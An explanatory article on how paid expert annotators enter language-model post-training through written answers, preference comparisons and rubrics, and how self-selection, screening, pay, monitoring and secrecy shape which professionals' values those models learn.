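# How the selection of paid expert evaluators shapes the values AI models learn

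## How do paid experts' judgments enter a language model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. After this stage, a model can continue almost any text, including false or dangerous text, but it has no consistent way of answering questions. A second stage, called post-training, shapes how the model answers and behaves, and AI companies pay people to produce and judge examples for this stage. Anyone who labels, rates or compares such material is called an annotator. Some annotators are expert contractors, such as doctors, lawyers, scientists and writers, whom companies pay by the task or the hour for their professional or academic judgment.

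Paid experts choose to apply, pass entry tests, and keep the work only while reviewers are satisfied, so they are not a random sample of their professions. If those who remain judge answers differently from their colleagues or from the public, models may learn a narrower idea of a good answer than either group holds. How much this matters depends partly on how one doctor's opinion of one answer changes a model that millions of people use.

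In an invented example, a parent tells a chatbot that a two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms has a fever, and asks how much paracetamol to give and whether to see a doctor. The usual single dose is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 120 to 180 milligrams for this child. A doctor's view of this exchange can reach the model in three main ways.

### Writing the answer

The company can ask the doctor to write the reply the model should give. Training then makes the model more likely to produce each word of the doctor's reply, given the question and the words before it. Engineers call this step supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

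A model trained to imitate a doctor's answer learns from everything in it, including the 180-milligram dose, the reassuring first sentence, and the advice to call a clinic if the fever lasts past the third day. A doctor who finds such advice fussy will leave it out, and the model won't learn to give it.

### Comparing two answers

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. On the second route, the model produces several answers and the doctor says which are better. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Their annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

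No company can ask a doctor about every answer a model tries out during training, so it trains a stand-in. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, r, for how good the answer is. The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. Rearranged, it gives the score gap for a given preference: rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). For a 60% preference the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41; for 75% it is 1.10, and for 90% it is 2.20. Adding five points to every score changes nothing, because the formula depends only on the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.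 So if 100 doctors see the same pair and 60 choose A, the best-fitting gap for that pair taken alone is about 0.41.

The result is different if the company first takes a majority vote and records only that A won. The 40 dissenting votes disappear from the data, and for that pair alone a wider gap always fits better, so no finite gap is best. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats whether to preserve disagreement among annotators or average it out as one of the basic choices in designing such training.

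The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty, with a weight they call β, for drifting too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning had produced. Under their formula, if two answers were equally likely beforehand, ideal training would favour the higher-scoring one by odds of exp(gap/β) to 1, where the gap is the difference between their scores. With a gap of 0.41 and an illustrative β of 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1. A 60–40 split among doctors would then produce a model that gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal and mixes in other aims, but it still pushes the model towards the majority's answer, even when the majority is modest.

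Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Coyne notes that this changes little about the annotators' role.

### Writing a rubric

On the third route the doctor judges no particular answer. The doctor writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and an AI grader applies it. For the feverish child it might look like this:

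| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a single dose between 120 and 180 mg | +10 | Yes |
| Names danger signs that need urgent care, such as a stiff neck | +6 | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days | +4 | No |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No |

This answer earns 16 of 20 available points, or 80%. If the doctor had given the third criterion ten points instead of four, the same answer would earn 16 of 26, or 62%.

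The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025 and for which physicians wrote the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reproduces the instructions for the AI grader, which must return a yes or a no with an explanation. If a criterion contains several requirements, the grader may return yes only if the answer it is grading meets them all. This route is attractive because of its scale. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, all written after the physicians had finished their part. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judged 41,180 criteria, each in a separate request.

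HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of score can serve as a training reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Because expert-written rubrics were scarce, it used AI models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes more recent work in which expert-written criteria supplied the reward. Rubrics are appealing because a program can check a sum or run code but cannot check whether advice to a worried parent was good.

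A doctor who writes a rubric decides what counts and how much, but another company's model decides whether an answer meets the standard, and it adds some judgment of its own. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared GPT-4.1 with 60,896 grades from physicians and gave it a score of 0.707, where 1 would mean full agreement. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, since several physicians graded each item and no grader can match people who disagree with each other. Grader models also differ from one another. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical models, found Google's Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria that physicians had written for individual conversations, and for that reason did not compare its scores with published ones.

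### Experts and AI judges since 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also relied on crowdworkers in 2022 and, as Coyne recounts, mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

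By 2026, AI developers were using experienced professionals as well as general annotators to produce training data. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by European law, that it worked with "experienced professionals" to create data representing real-world knowledge work. It does not name the professions or say how many people took part. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic still reports hiring "crowd workers" through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for its Gemini models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families and found only limited detail on how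 developers select and train annotators, or on how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data.

Over the same years, AI systems took over part of the judging, which engineers call AI feedback. The best-known form is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a model applies them. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes two phases. First, the model drafts a reply, criticises it against the principles and rewrites it, and the rewritten replies become training examples. Then the model produces pairs of replies, and a second model judges which reply in each pair better fits the principles. In the fever case, the first phase replaces the doctor who writes an answer, and the second replaces the doctor who compares two answers. According to Coyne, early studies found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on standard tests, or better, and cost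 much less.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both give written principles a central place in training. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, both to generate data and to rank responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trains its models to reason before they answer, and that this reasoning lets them follow its specific guidelines and policies. OpenAI also used its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, to write training data. Both companies still use people's judgments to some extent, and Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists human feedback and ratings alongside prepared examples and Constitutional AI. Neither company publishes the proportions, so an outsider cannot tell whether experts' judgments supply half of what steers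 a current model or a fiftieth. Labels from an AI judge may also reflect which people were selected as raters, since the judge itself may have gone through post-training on human ratings.

### Skill and value in the same label

The parent's message calls for two kinds of judgment. Whether 180 milligrams is safe for a 12-kilogram child is a matter of skill, because it has a right answer that medical training helps a person to know. How blunt the reply should be, how far it should defer to the parent's own sense of the situation, and how readily it should send the family to a clinic are matters of value. Doctors know facts that bear on the clinic question, such as how often a three-day fever turns out to be serious, but their training does not determine how to weigh a wasted visit against a missed infection.

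A single label usually covers both the facts in an answer and the values it expresses. Suppose answer A gives the right dose and says that no visit is necessary unless danger signs appear, while answer B doubles the dose and urges a visit today. The doctor picks A because of the dose. The record contains only the choice of A, so the reward model will tend to raise its scores for anything that distinguishes A from B, including A's relaxed attitude to clinic visits. Other pairs can correct this if they combine right doses with cautious advice. If the accurate answers in most of the data are also the cautious ones, or the relaxed ones, the reward model has little evidence for separating accuracy from attitude.

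Ouyang and colleagues' form for annotators mixed checks for errors with judgments about values. Annotators rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes if it made up facts, failed to follow instructions, expressed a moral judgment or included content inappropriate for a customer assistant. The team put helpfulness first during training, then asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An equally skilled and conscientious annotator might well have ranked the same two answers differently under the two policies.

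Because each criterion in a rubric stands alone, rubrics can separate medical fact from judgments about caution, but only if their writers keep the two apart. HealthBench files many criteria about seeing a doctor under accuracy or completeness. To find out how much these mattered, *Does the Citation Matter?* searched for phrases such as "see a doctor" and "call 911" and removed the criteria that contained them. For 247 answers, no accuracy or completeness criteria remained. Some of the removed criteria will have been medical fact, because a person with crushing chest pain does need an ambulance. Others set a threshold for caution, and a keyword search cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

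Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing different people, or at least different procedures, for each. In Coyne's account, annotators may be extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, supplying evidence about something the designers don't know, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. To judge the dose, a company needs evidence, so it should look for experts. To judge what the public would find rude or patronising, it needs a representative group rather than a panel of paediatricians. The doctor who clicks on answer A may be doing all of these things at once, usually without instructions on which role to take.

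### Four points of selection

Selection affects these labels at four points. First, people decide whether to apply, which is where self-selection begins. Second, the company or its supplier decides whom to admit. Third, who stays depends on reviewers, who check work against other annotators' work or against gold items (test tasks whose answers the company has fixed in advance), and on contractors, who may choose to leave. Fourth, the company decides which labels to keep, and may discard or outvote unusual ones. Coyne's list of design decisions covers the last three points. The first is easy to forget because it comes before any company has looked at an applicant.

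Selection distorts the score gap only if getting through is connected to judging in a certain way. A company could reject nine doctors in ten without changing the gap, as long as the rejected and accepted doctors would have split the same way over the fever answers. Even a weak connection can matter, because such effects accumulate in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that 60% of all paediatricians, the target population whose judgments the data should represent, prefer the more cautious of two replies. Suppose also that at each of the four points the cautious doctors, or their labels, are 1.2 times as likely to get through, say 60 in 100 against 50 in 100. After all four points, they are about 2.07 times as likely to have got through. The cautious share of the surviving labels rises from 60% to about 76%, and the score gap rises from 0.41 to 1.13. The figure of 1.2 is invented, but a difference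 of that size at any one point would be hard to notice.

Early evidence on whether a model learns to satisfy only the annotators who trained it is fairly reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. The team also divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so they had learned little that was peculiar to particular individuals. But the annotators were general contractors rather than experts, and people with quite different values could all prefer InstructGPT to a much clumsier model. The screened and unscreened annotators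 also came from the same suppliers, so the comparison does not show how people who never sign up for such work would have judged.

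## Who takes the work, and who stays away?

Most doctors, lawyers and writers have never trained an AI model. Two surveys from 2025 describe people in the United States who chose to do this work. One portrays highly educated people who fit flexible work around other jobs and their families. In the other, the median worker earns $15 an hour and a quarter of respondents rely on public assistance.

### Two surveys of American data workers

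The consultancy Oxford Economics carried out the larger survey for Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Scale AI helped OpenAI find its InstructGPT annotators and owns Outlier, a platform where people sign up for annotation tasks. In October 2025 Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of Outlier's American annotators and received 914 usable responses.

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, published the smaller survey, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, in September 2025. The union organises people at Google's parent company and its suppliers. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The term "data workers" covers content moderators and some technical writers as well as annotators.

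| | Oxford Economics for Scale AI | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 914, all on Outlier | 160, at 28 suppliers |
| Route to respondents | Emails to a random selection of annotators | Social media and worker networks |
| Women | 58% | 52% |
| White | About two-thirds | 80% |
| At least a bachelor's degree | 84% | No figure |
| Median pay | No figure | $15 an hour |
| Other paid work | About 50% had a job or business outside gig work | 55% had at least one other job |
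| Motives and beliefs | 94% came for the income, 69% out of interest in AI | 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers |

Outlier's annotators differ most clearly from other American workers in their education. The share of respondents with a bachelor's degree was twice the 42% found in the workforce as a whole, and more than four in ten had a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with 17% of the workforce. Oxford Economics also reports that 94% of respondents had some other professional or educational activity, but that total includes stay-at-home parents, retired people and those whose only other work was freelance.

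Inviting workers at random does not ensure that those who reply are representative. Oxford Economics gives no response rate, so readers cannot tell whether the 914 respondents were most of those invited or one in fifty. Workers who had given up on Outlier in disgust had little reason to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire about it. Scale AI also helped prepare the questions, and the published statements about motives list only attractions, such as income, flexible hours and professional development. These factors probably tilt the results towards contented workers.

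The union survey is probably biased in the other direction. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questions on union members before posting the survey on social media, and the largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Many of the workers they quote rate Google products. A contractor who is happy with the pay has less reason to fill in a union's questionnaire about working conditions. Of those who did respond, 22% said they had been homeless because they could not afford housing, but this sample can't be used to estimate the rate among all American data workers.

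The two surveys cover different companies and mostly ask different questions, so averaging them would not cancel out their biases. Their results are compatible, because the same person may find AI interesting, need the money and believe that the work will put other people out of work. A few people may even have answered both surveys, since Scale AI was one of the larger employers in the union survey.

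### What the specialists earn

Neither survey has much data on the surgeons and corporate lawyers whom data companies advertise to their clients. When Oxford Economics asked for people's main area of work, 21% said language, 18% creative writing, 13% general projects, 6% biology and 5% mathematics. The published breakdown doesn't list medicine or law separately, and the report contains no pay rates. AWU-CWA and TechEquity calculated their median from 137 hourly wages after excluding two that were much higher. Excluding two values hardly changes a median calculated from so many, but if they were specialists' wages rather than typing errors, those two workers were the only such specialists in the sample.

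The best information on this group comes from job listings and journalism, much of it about Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce data for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) found Mercor listings that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Rates elsewhere go higher. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some of whom receive hundreds of dollars an hour. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported that one radiologist earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. The highest figure in circulation is in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000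 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

At the other end, Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a graphic designer in her fifties whom Mercor paid $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for Meta. About 5,000 people worked on the project. Mercor closed it in November 2025 and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

Hourly rates can also mislead people about what contractors earn. According to Angelo, Mercor claims on its website that it pays an average of $86 an hour and a total of about $2 million a day. Dzieza reports Mercor's figure of around 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. Together, these figures work out to about $470 per person per week, or between five and six hours of work each if $86 is the average for hours actually worked. Some contractors work full weeks, so many others must work very little.

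Whether a rate attracts someone depends on what else they could do with the hour. A finance expert with a full-time job at a bank may not give up an evening for $150, while one who recently left the bank may take every hour on offer. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, by Gretel Kahn, draws on interviews with four freelance journalists. Two earned more from training AI than from journalism. The other two, who worked for a start-up in Germany and a data company in India, usually earned less.

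### Need of money

Both surveys included measures of financial need. Oxford Economics found that 87% of respondents spent their Outlier income on living costs. Without the work, nearly all said they would look for other income, 39% would cut their spending, 16% would run down their savings and 13% would borrow. In the union survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

Most people in any occupation would agree that they took the job partly for the pay, so the 94% of surveyed annotators who came for the income don't show that need selects some professionals over others. To show that, a survey would have to compare annotators' finances with those of colleagues who don't annotate, and neither survey does.

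Reporters have found many people who badly needed the work. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. One, whom the article calls Katya, had moved from freelance journalism to content marketing, and then AI took over much of that work too. When Mercor first asked her to do an interview with an AI, she closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed and in a hurry to find somewhere to live, she agreed. Chris drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the production company began using ChatGPT instead. An online tutor lost his job to a chatbot and now marks, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips start and stop speaking.

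Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives a wider list of these workers: professionals coping with layoffs, underemployed writers and artists, full-time employees with side jobs, and recent advanced-degree graduates who cannot find work. In 2025, the early-career job site Handshake began connecting its job seekers with AI training work. In August of that year, it had over 16% fewer job postings than a year before, and each posting drew 26% more applications.

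Some professionals clearly take this work because they lost other work, but their share of the workforce is unknown. In Oxford Economics' survey of people on Outlier, 16% of respondents were freelancing while they looked for a job, and 23% already had a full-time one. Among those with jobs or businesses, 48% were in mid-career and 32% held senior positions. These figures are hard to compare with Dzieza's reporting, because its sources mostly worked for Mercor and reporters tend to seek out people with a story to tell.

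Layoffs matter for the training data if they hit some kinds of professional harder than others. A content marketer and an investigative reporter may both call themselves writers, but they probably disagree about what makes a paragraph good. If the marketer has lost more work to AI, the marketer is more likely to be grading paragraphs. People who have left an employer may also be easier to recruit than those still there. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI was using former investment bankers to train models in Wall Street's entry-level work. Current bankers often need their employer's permission for outside work, and banks have little reason to allow this kind.

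Recruiters and word of mouth also affect who hears about the work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) opens with a recent journalism graduate who had never heard of Outlier until its recruiter wrote to her. One of Dzieza's screenwriters found Mercor through a link in a Writers Guild Facebook group. Mercor pays several hundred dollars for a referral. Of the journalists Kahn interviewed, one found the work through a brother and another through a friend. Friends tend to resemble one another, so referrals can reproduce whatever slant the first recruits had.

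### Free hours at short notice

The surveys have better data on time than on almost anything else. In the Oxford survey, 91% of respondents said flexibility had drawn them to the work. 14% spent less than five hours a week on it, and 9% spent forty or more.

That spread matters because people who work longer generally produce more labels. If everyone worked the middle of the range they ticked, and people in the top range worked 45 hours, the 23% who worked at least 30 hours a week supplied about 45% of all hours, while the 30% who worked fewer than ten supplied about 7%. Nearly three-quarters of the annotators with full-time jobs worked fewer than 19 hours a week. Freelancers and stay-at-home parents were more likely to work long weeks, and over 10% of each group annotated for more than 40 hours a week. A profile of the people on the platform therefore overstates how much of the training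 data comes from professionals with full-time jobs.

Much of the work also arrives without warning. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account, the writer joins a project meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months. It provides 10 hours a week for two weeks, with constant stops and starts, then ends one morning. Dzieza traces this pattern to how AI companies develop models. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a supplier to find chemists. Once the chemists have produced a batch of data, the supplier pauses the project while the developer tests the effect. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, want only organic chemists, or switch suppliers.

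Contractors may see tasks appear at seven in the evening and disappear an hour later. Katya described colleagues jumping on new tasks "like piranhas", and she began leaving the dinner table when a notification sounded. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. More than half said they were not paid for qualification tests.

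A surgeon in theatre or a barrister in court can't stop to answer a message like that. The work suits people who are at home and free for much of the day, some of whom could do few other jobs. In the union survey 34% reported a disability, and several interviewees said that illness or caring responsibilities ruled out conventional employment. This may bring more people with disabilities and carers into the pool, who are often missing from professional workplaces, but it probably leaves out those with the busiest practices. Neither survey compares annotators with the rest of their professions on this point.

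### Comfort with AI

Oxford Economics asked respondents whether interest in or passion for the AI industry had drawn them to the role. Of those who answered, 69% agreed, including 35% who agreed strongly. Half saw themselves working in AI, computing or a related field in five to ten years, and 75% hoped to use their new skills in such a job.

The Oxford Economics survey doesn't show that people who like AI are more likely to take work training it, though that may well be true. People can be interested in an industry without approving of it. Oxford Economics also put the question only to annotators, so the 69% can't be compared with a figure for teachers or biologists outside the industry. The annotators had also already started the work when they answered. All four journalists in the Reuters Institute article said that working on the technology had made them more comfortable with it. If that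 is common, some of the enthusiasm in the Oxford survey is a result of the work rather than a reason for taking it. Asking people on the day they signed up, and again six months later, would separate the two.

Workers can be comfortable with AI and still have strong worries about it. In the union survey, 74% of workers were concerned about AI's part in spreading disinformation, 54% about surveillance and 47% about its use to suppress free speech. One senior rater called AI "great" and was sure it could never replace their talents, but objected to how the industry treats its workers. These workers may be more critical of AI companies than of AI.

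Neither survey reports respondents' politics, religion or personality, so we can't tell from them whether people who take this work are more willing than their colleagues to judge by criteria someone else has written. Sex and education are only weak clues to these traits. In the United States both are related to how people vote, so a pool made up mostly of women and graduates probably leans further left than the public. But only a comparison within the profession could show whether Outlier's biologists differ from other biologists.

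### Monitoring and secrecy

Before Katya could begin, Mercor required her to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software called Insightful on her computer. Insightful records working time to the second, and Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. If a few minutes pass without typing, the worker gets a message asking whether they have been working. Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop contractors from passing off a chatbot's answers as their own.

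Professionals are unlikely to all feel the same about being asked to install the software. Many lawyers already account for their day in six-minute units, while a screenwriter may never have filled in a timesheet. A doctor might refuse because patients' records are on the same computer. Mercor could count how many people receive an offer and then drop out when asked to install the software, but neither Dzieza nor either survey gives that number. The closest evidence is from the union survey, which found that 69% of respondents had to meet time targets, and that more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. It is unknown how many people turned the work down because of this pressure.

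Some experts who stay don't accept monitoring by the Insightful software. Chris began switching it off to read instructions, and if he ran over the target time, he finished the task unpaid. When Mercor cut a retail expert's target from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, she also turned the software off and asked chatbots to help her write the questions. In such cases, the people who remain have learned to work around the monitoring and time targets, and the records make them look faster than they are.

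Secrecy is another barrier. Contractors generally know a project by a codename and the customer as "the client", and confidentiality agreements stop them from describing the work in any detail. A contractor for Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that this hurts people's CVs. Secrecy should therefore matter more to a young lawyer building a reputation than to a retired one.

Secrecy also makes it harder to refuse a particular job on moral grounds. One worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had labelled satellite images and still wondered what they were for. Someone who would help to train a medical chatbot but not a weapons system often can't tell which one a task is for. They must then either take work whose purpose they don't know or leave the industry, and the people most careful about consequences have the strongest reason to leave.

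### Objections to automating one's own profession

Believing that the work will destroy jobs doesn't keep everyone away. In the union survey, 52% of respondents thought they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% thought it would replace them personally. These respondents either took the work despite this belief or came to hold it later, and the survey doesn't show how many other people held the same belief and declined the work.

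In interviews, workers describe how they live with the conflict. Lindsay, a graphic designer interviewed by Dzieza, blames AI for the loss of 85% of her paid work within a year and says of Mercor, "I swallowed my hatred and signed up." Axios found many workers who see training AI as perhaps the only way to stay relevant. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. He reasoned in a Wall Street Journal interview, retold by Futurism, that the technology would go ahead without him. For any one person this argument is hard to fault, since a single contractor's refusal changes almost nothing. It would fail if most of a profession refused together, but confidentiality agreements make it difficult for contractors even to find each other.

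Clear cases of people who left on principle are harder to find. Bisma Farooq, the Indian journalist in the Reuters Institute article, stopped taking tasks after what she called an existential crisis, but she also disliked competing for assignments and felt the work was dulling her creativity. Katya decided to apply for a job at a coffee shop because the money was no longer worth it. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity came to believe the industry treats people as things to be used and decided to become a chaplain, but by then his platform had already stopped giving him work.

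The effect of principle on who signs up probably depends on how badly people need money. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 writers, half object to training AI in their own craft, and 400, split equally between objectors and others, badly need money. Among those in need, 20% of objectors and 30% of the others sign up. Among the rest, the figures are 1% and 10%. Objectors then make up 43 of the 133 people who sign up, or 32%, compared with 50% of the original group. If layoffs double the number in need to 800, the same sign-up rates produce a pool of 211, and the objectors' share rises to 38%.

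These numbers are invented, but it seems plausible that the more people need the work, the fewer of them can afford to refuse it. Objectors may therefore be scarcer among the radiologists who train AI than among the copywriters, because most radiologists who do this work have a good income elsewhere, and those who object can afford to turn it down. If so, self-selection will skew the training data differently in different professions, and a correction that works for writers could be wrong for doctors.

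Neither survey could count the people who refused, because both covered only people who had taken the work. To count refusals, researchers would have to sample from a profession instead of a platform. For example, they could draw a random sample from a state bar association's membership list and ask each lawyer whether a data company had ever approached them, how they responded and why. If the questionnaire also covered politics, religion, finances and views on AI, researchers could compare the lawyers who took the work with their colleagues, which neither 2025 survey does.

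## How do companies decide whom to admit and keep?

Professionals who want to train AI models usually apply to a supplier rather than to the company that builds the model. Bianet describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen that find experts for developers such as OpenAI and Meta. A supplier may check applicants' credentials, interview them and test them. Once people are working, it may compare their answers with reference answers or with other annotators' answers, have reviewers score them, and track how long they take. It may also drop people from a project.

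Journalists have described recruitment, pay and time limits at Mercor and Scale AI in some detail. Research papers describe tests, gold items and agreement checks more fully, especially two that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022, but those two mostly concern general annotators rather than experts.

### Credentials and familiarity with AI

Credentials are easy to check and advertise. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which reprints passages from Dzieza's article, reports that Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, McKinsey principals and platinum recording artists. Clients can learn from these claims who is on a company's roster, but not who did a given piece of work or whether a particular expert did any.

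A medical licence is good evidence of a doctor's skill but weak evidence of their values. The requirements listed alongside the credential may matter more. One advertisement in the same article sought experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. That requirement would exclude someone who is reliably funny but can't explain why.

Mercor also looks for experts who are willing to help automate their own field. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody argues that a bank such as Goldman Sachs may not want to hand over data that would help to automate its business. AI developers therefore need former employees of such firms who understand the work and "are willing to train models to automate" it. That requirement excludes people who object to automating the work more strongly than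 they need the money, even if they are well qualified.

A Russian research project required its expert evaluators to have experience of using language models. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's test, POLLUX, which measures how well language models write in Russian. Panels of experts in fields such as law, journalism, literature and science wrote 2,100 tasks and graded the answers of seven models. The experts also needed a relevant education and experience in their field, and the team preferred people who had already helped to build training data.

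Experts who have used chatbots may be better judges, because they can recognise padding that a newcomer might take for thoroughness. They may also be more forgiving of a style they have grown used to, and requiring prior use shuts out experts who avoid these tools on principle. Martynov and colleagues showed their experts AI-written texts before grading began, so that they would know the typical patterns. If a briefing like that is enough, the entry requirement excludes people for little gain. To find out, a project would have to admit some equally qualified non-users and compare their grades with those of users. POLLUX tested models rather than training them, but a developer that copied its rule would add a formal barrier to whatever self-selection already takes place.

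### The interview with Melvin

Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It kept the method when it moved into training data, and Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, lists the AI interview system as part of Mercor's platform. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* retells how Katya, the former journalist, greeted an interviewer called Melvin over webcam. She then joined a project in which hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made those answers ideal.

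An interview of this kind favours people who can describe their work aloud, on camera, to a program. Other effects depend on how the program scores answers. If it checks answers against a list of expected points, it will favour applicants who name each one, which is also a useful habit for writing rubrics. If it rewards fluency, it may favour people who sound confident and speak the interview language well. Mercor could check for either effect by asking human specialists to assess the same recordings without seeing Melvin's scores.

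The format itself also puts some people off, as it did Katya at first.

### Qualification tests

A qualification test, which asks applicants to do a sample of the work, can teach as well as select. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which online workers argued with each other over the right answer to a question. In early trials, workers got little training and performed inconsistently, and some rushed through the instructions. Filtering them by their scores on gold questions didn't help, because it didn't teach them the rules. The researchers replaced this filter with a quiz that introduced the relevant rules with each question and gave feedback on every answer.

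Someone who passes a quiz like this has shown that they are willing to learn the designers' rules and apply them, which is close to criterion compliance. Designers need this for tasks with complicated rules and definite answers. But if the task were a question of judgment, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a worried parent, the same quiz would teach applicants the designers' taste and then test them on it.

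Training also takes time, and when it is unpaid, it gives a further advantage to people with time to spare. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, John, from Brighton, did 36 hours of paid work for Outlier in three months and 12 hours of unpaid training. If all the paid hours earned his starting rate of $15 an hour, he averaged $11.25 an hour across work and training. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened.

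### How OpenAI chose its annotators in 2022

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put applicants through a screening process with four parts.

1. The researchers collected prompts and answers, some of which could provoke strong negative feelings because they were, for example, toxic, sexual, violent or political. They marked the sensitive ones themselves, then measured how often each applicant marked the same ones.
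2. Applicants ranked several AI-written answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Applicants wrote replies to sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The team looked for at least 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the team used its judgment to make the final choice from anonymised results.

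The first three parts measured how closely an applicant's judgement matched the researchers'. OpenAI also wanted a team that could recognise offence across many groups, but it could not legally hire people by their demographic characteristics, so the fourth part asked applicants what they knew about different groups. These aims can conflict, because an applicant who understands a religious community may lose a mark for flagging an answer that researchers unfamiliar with that community considered harmless.

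A cutoff of 75% can separate people sharply. On a hypothetical test of 100 comparisons with a strict pass mark of 75, someone who would agree with the researchers on 80% of all possible questions passes about 91% of the time. Someone who would agree on 73% passes about 37% of the time, and someone who would agree on 65% passes only about 2% of the time. OpenAI's soft cutoff will have been less strict. Even so, 75% was a demanding standard for this work. The annotators OpenAI hired agreed with each other about 73% of the time on the real task, and members of a group that took no screening test agreed with each other slightly more often.

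Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, besides their annotators' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers and, through them, of OpenAI. They explained that they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The screening test had already favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

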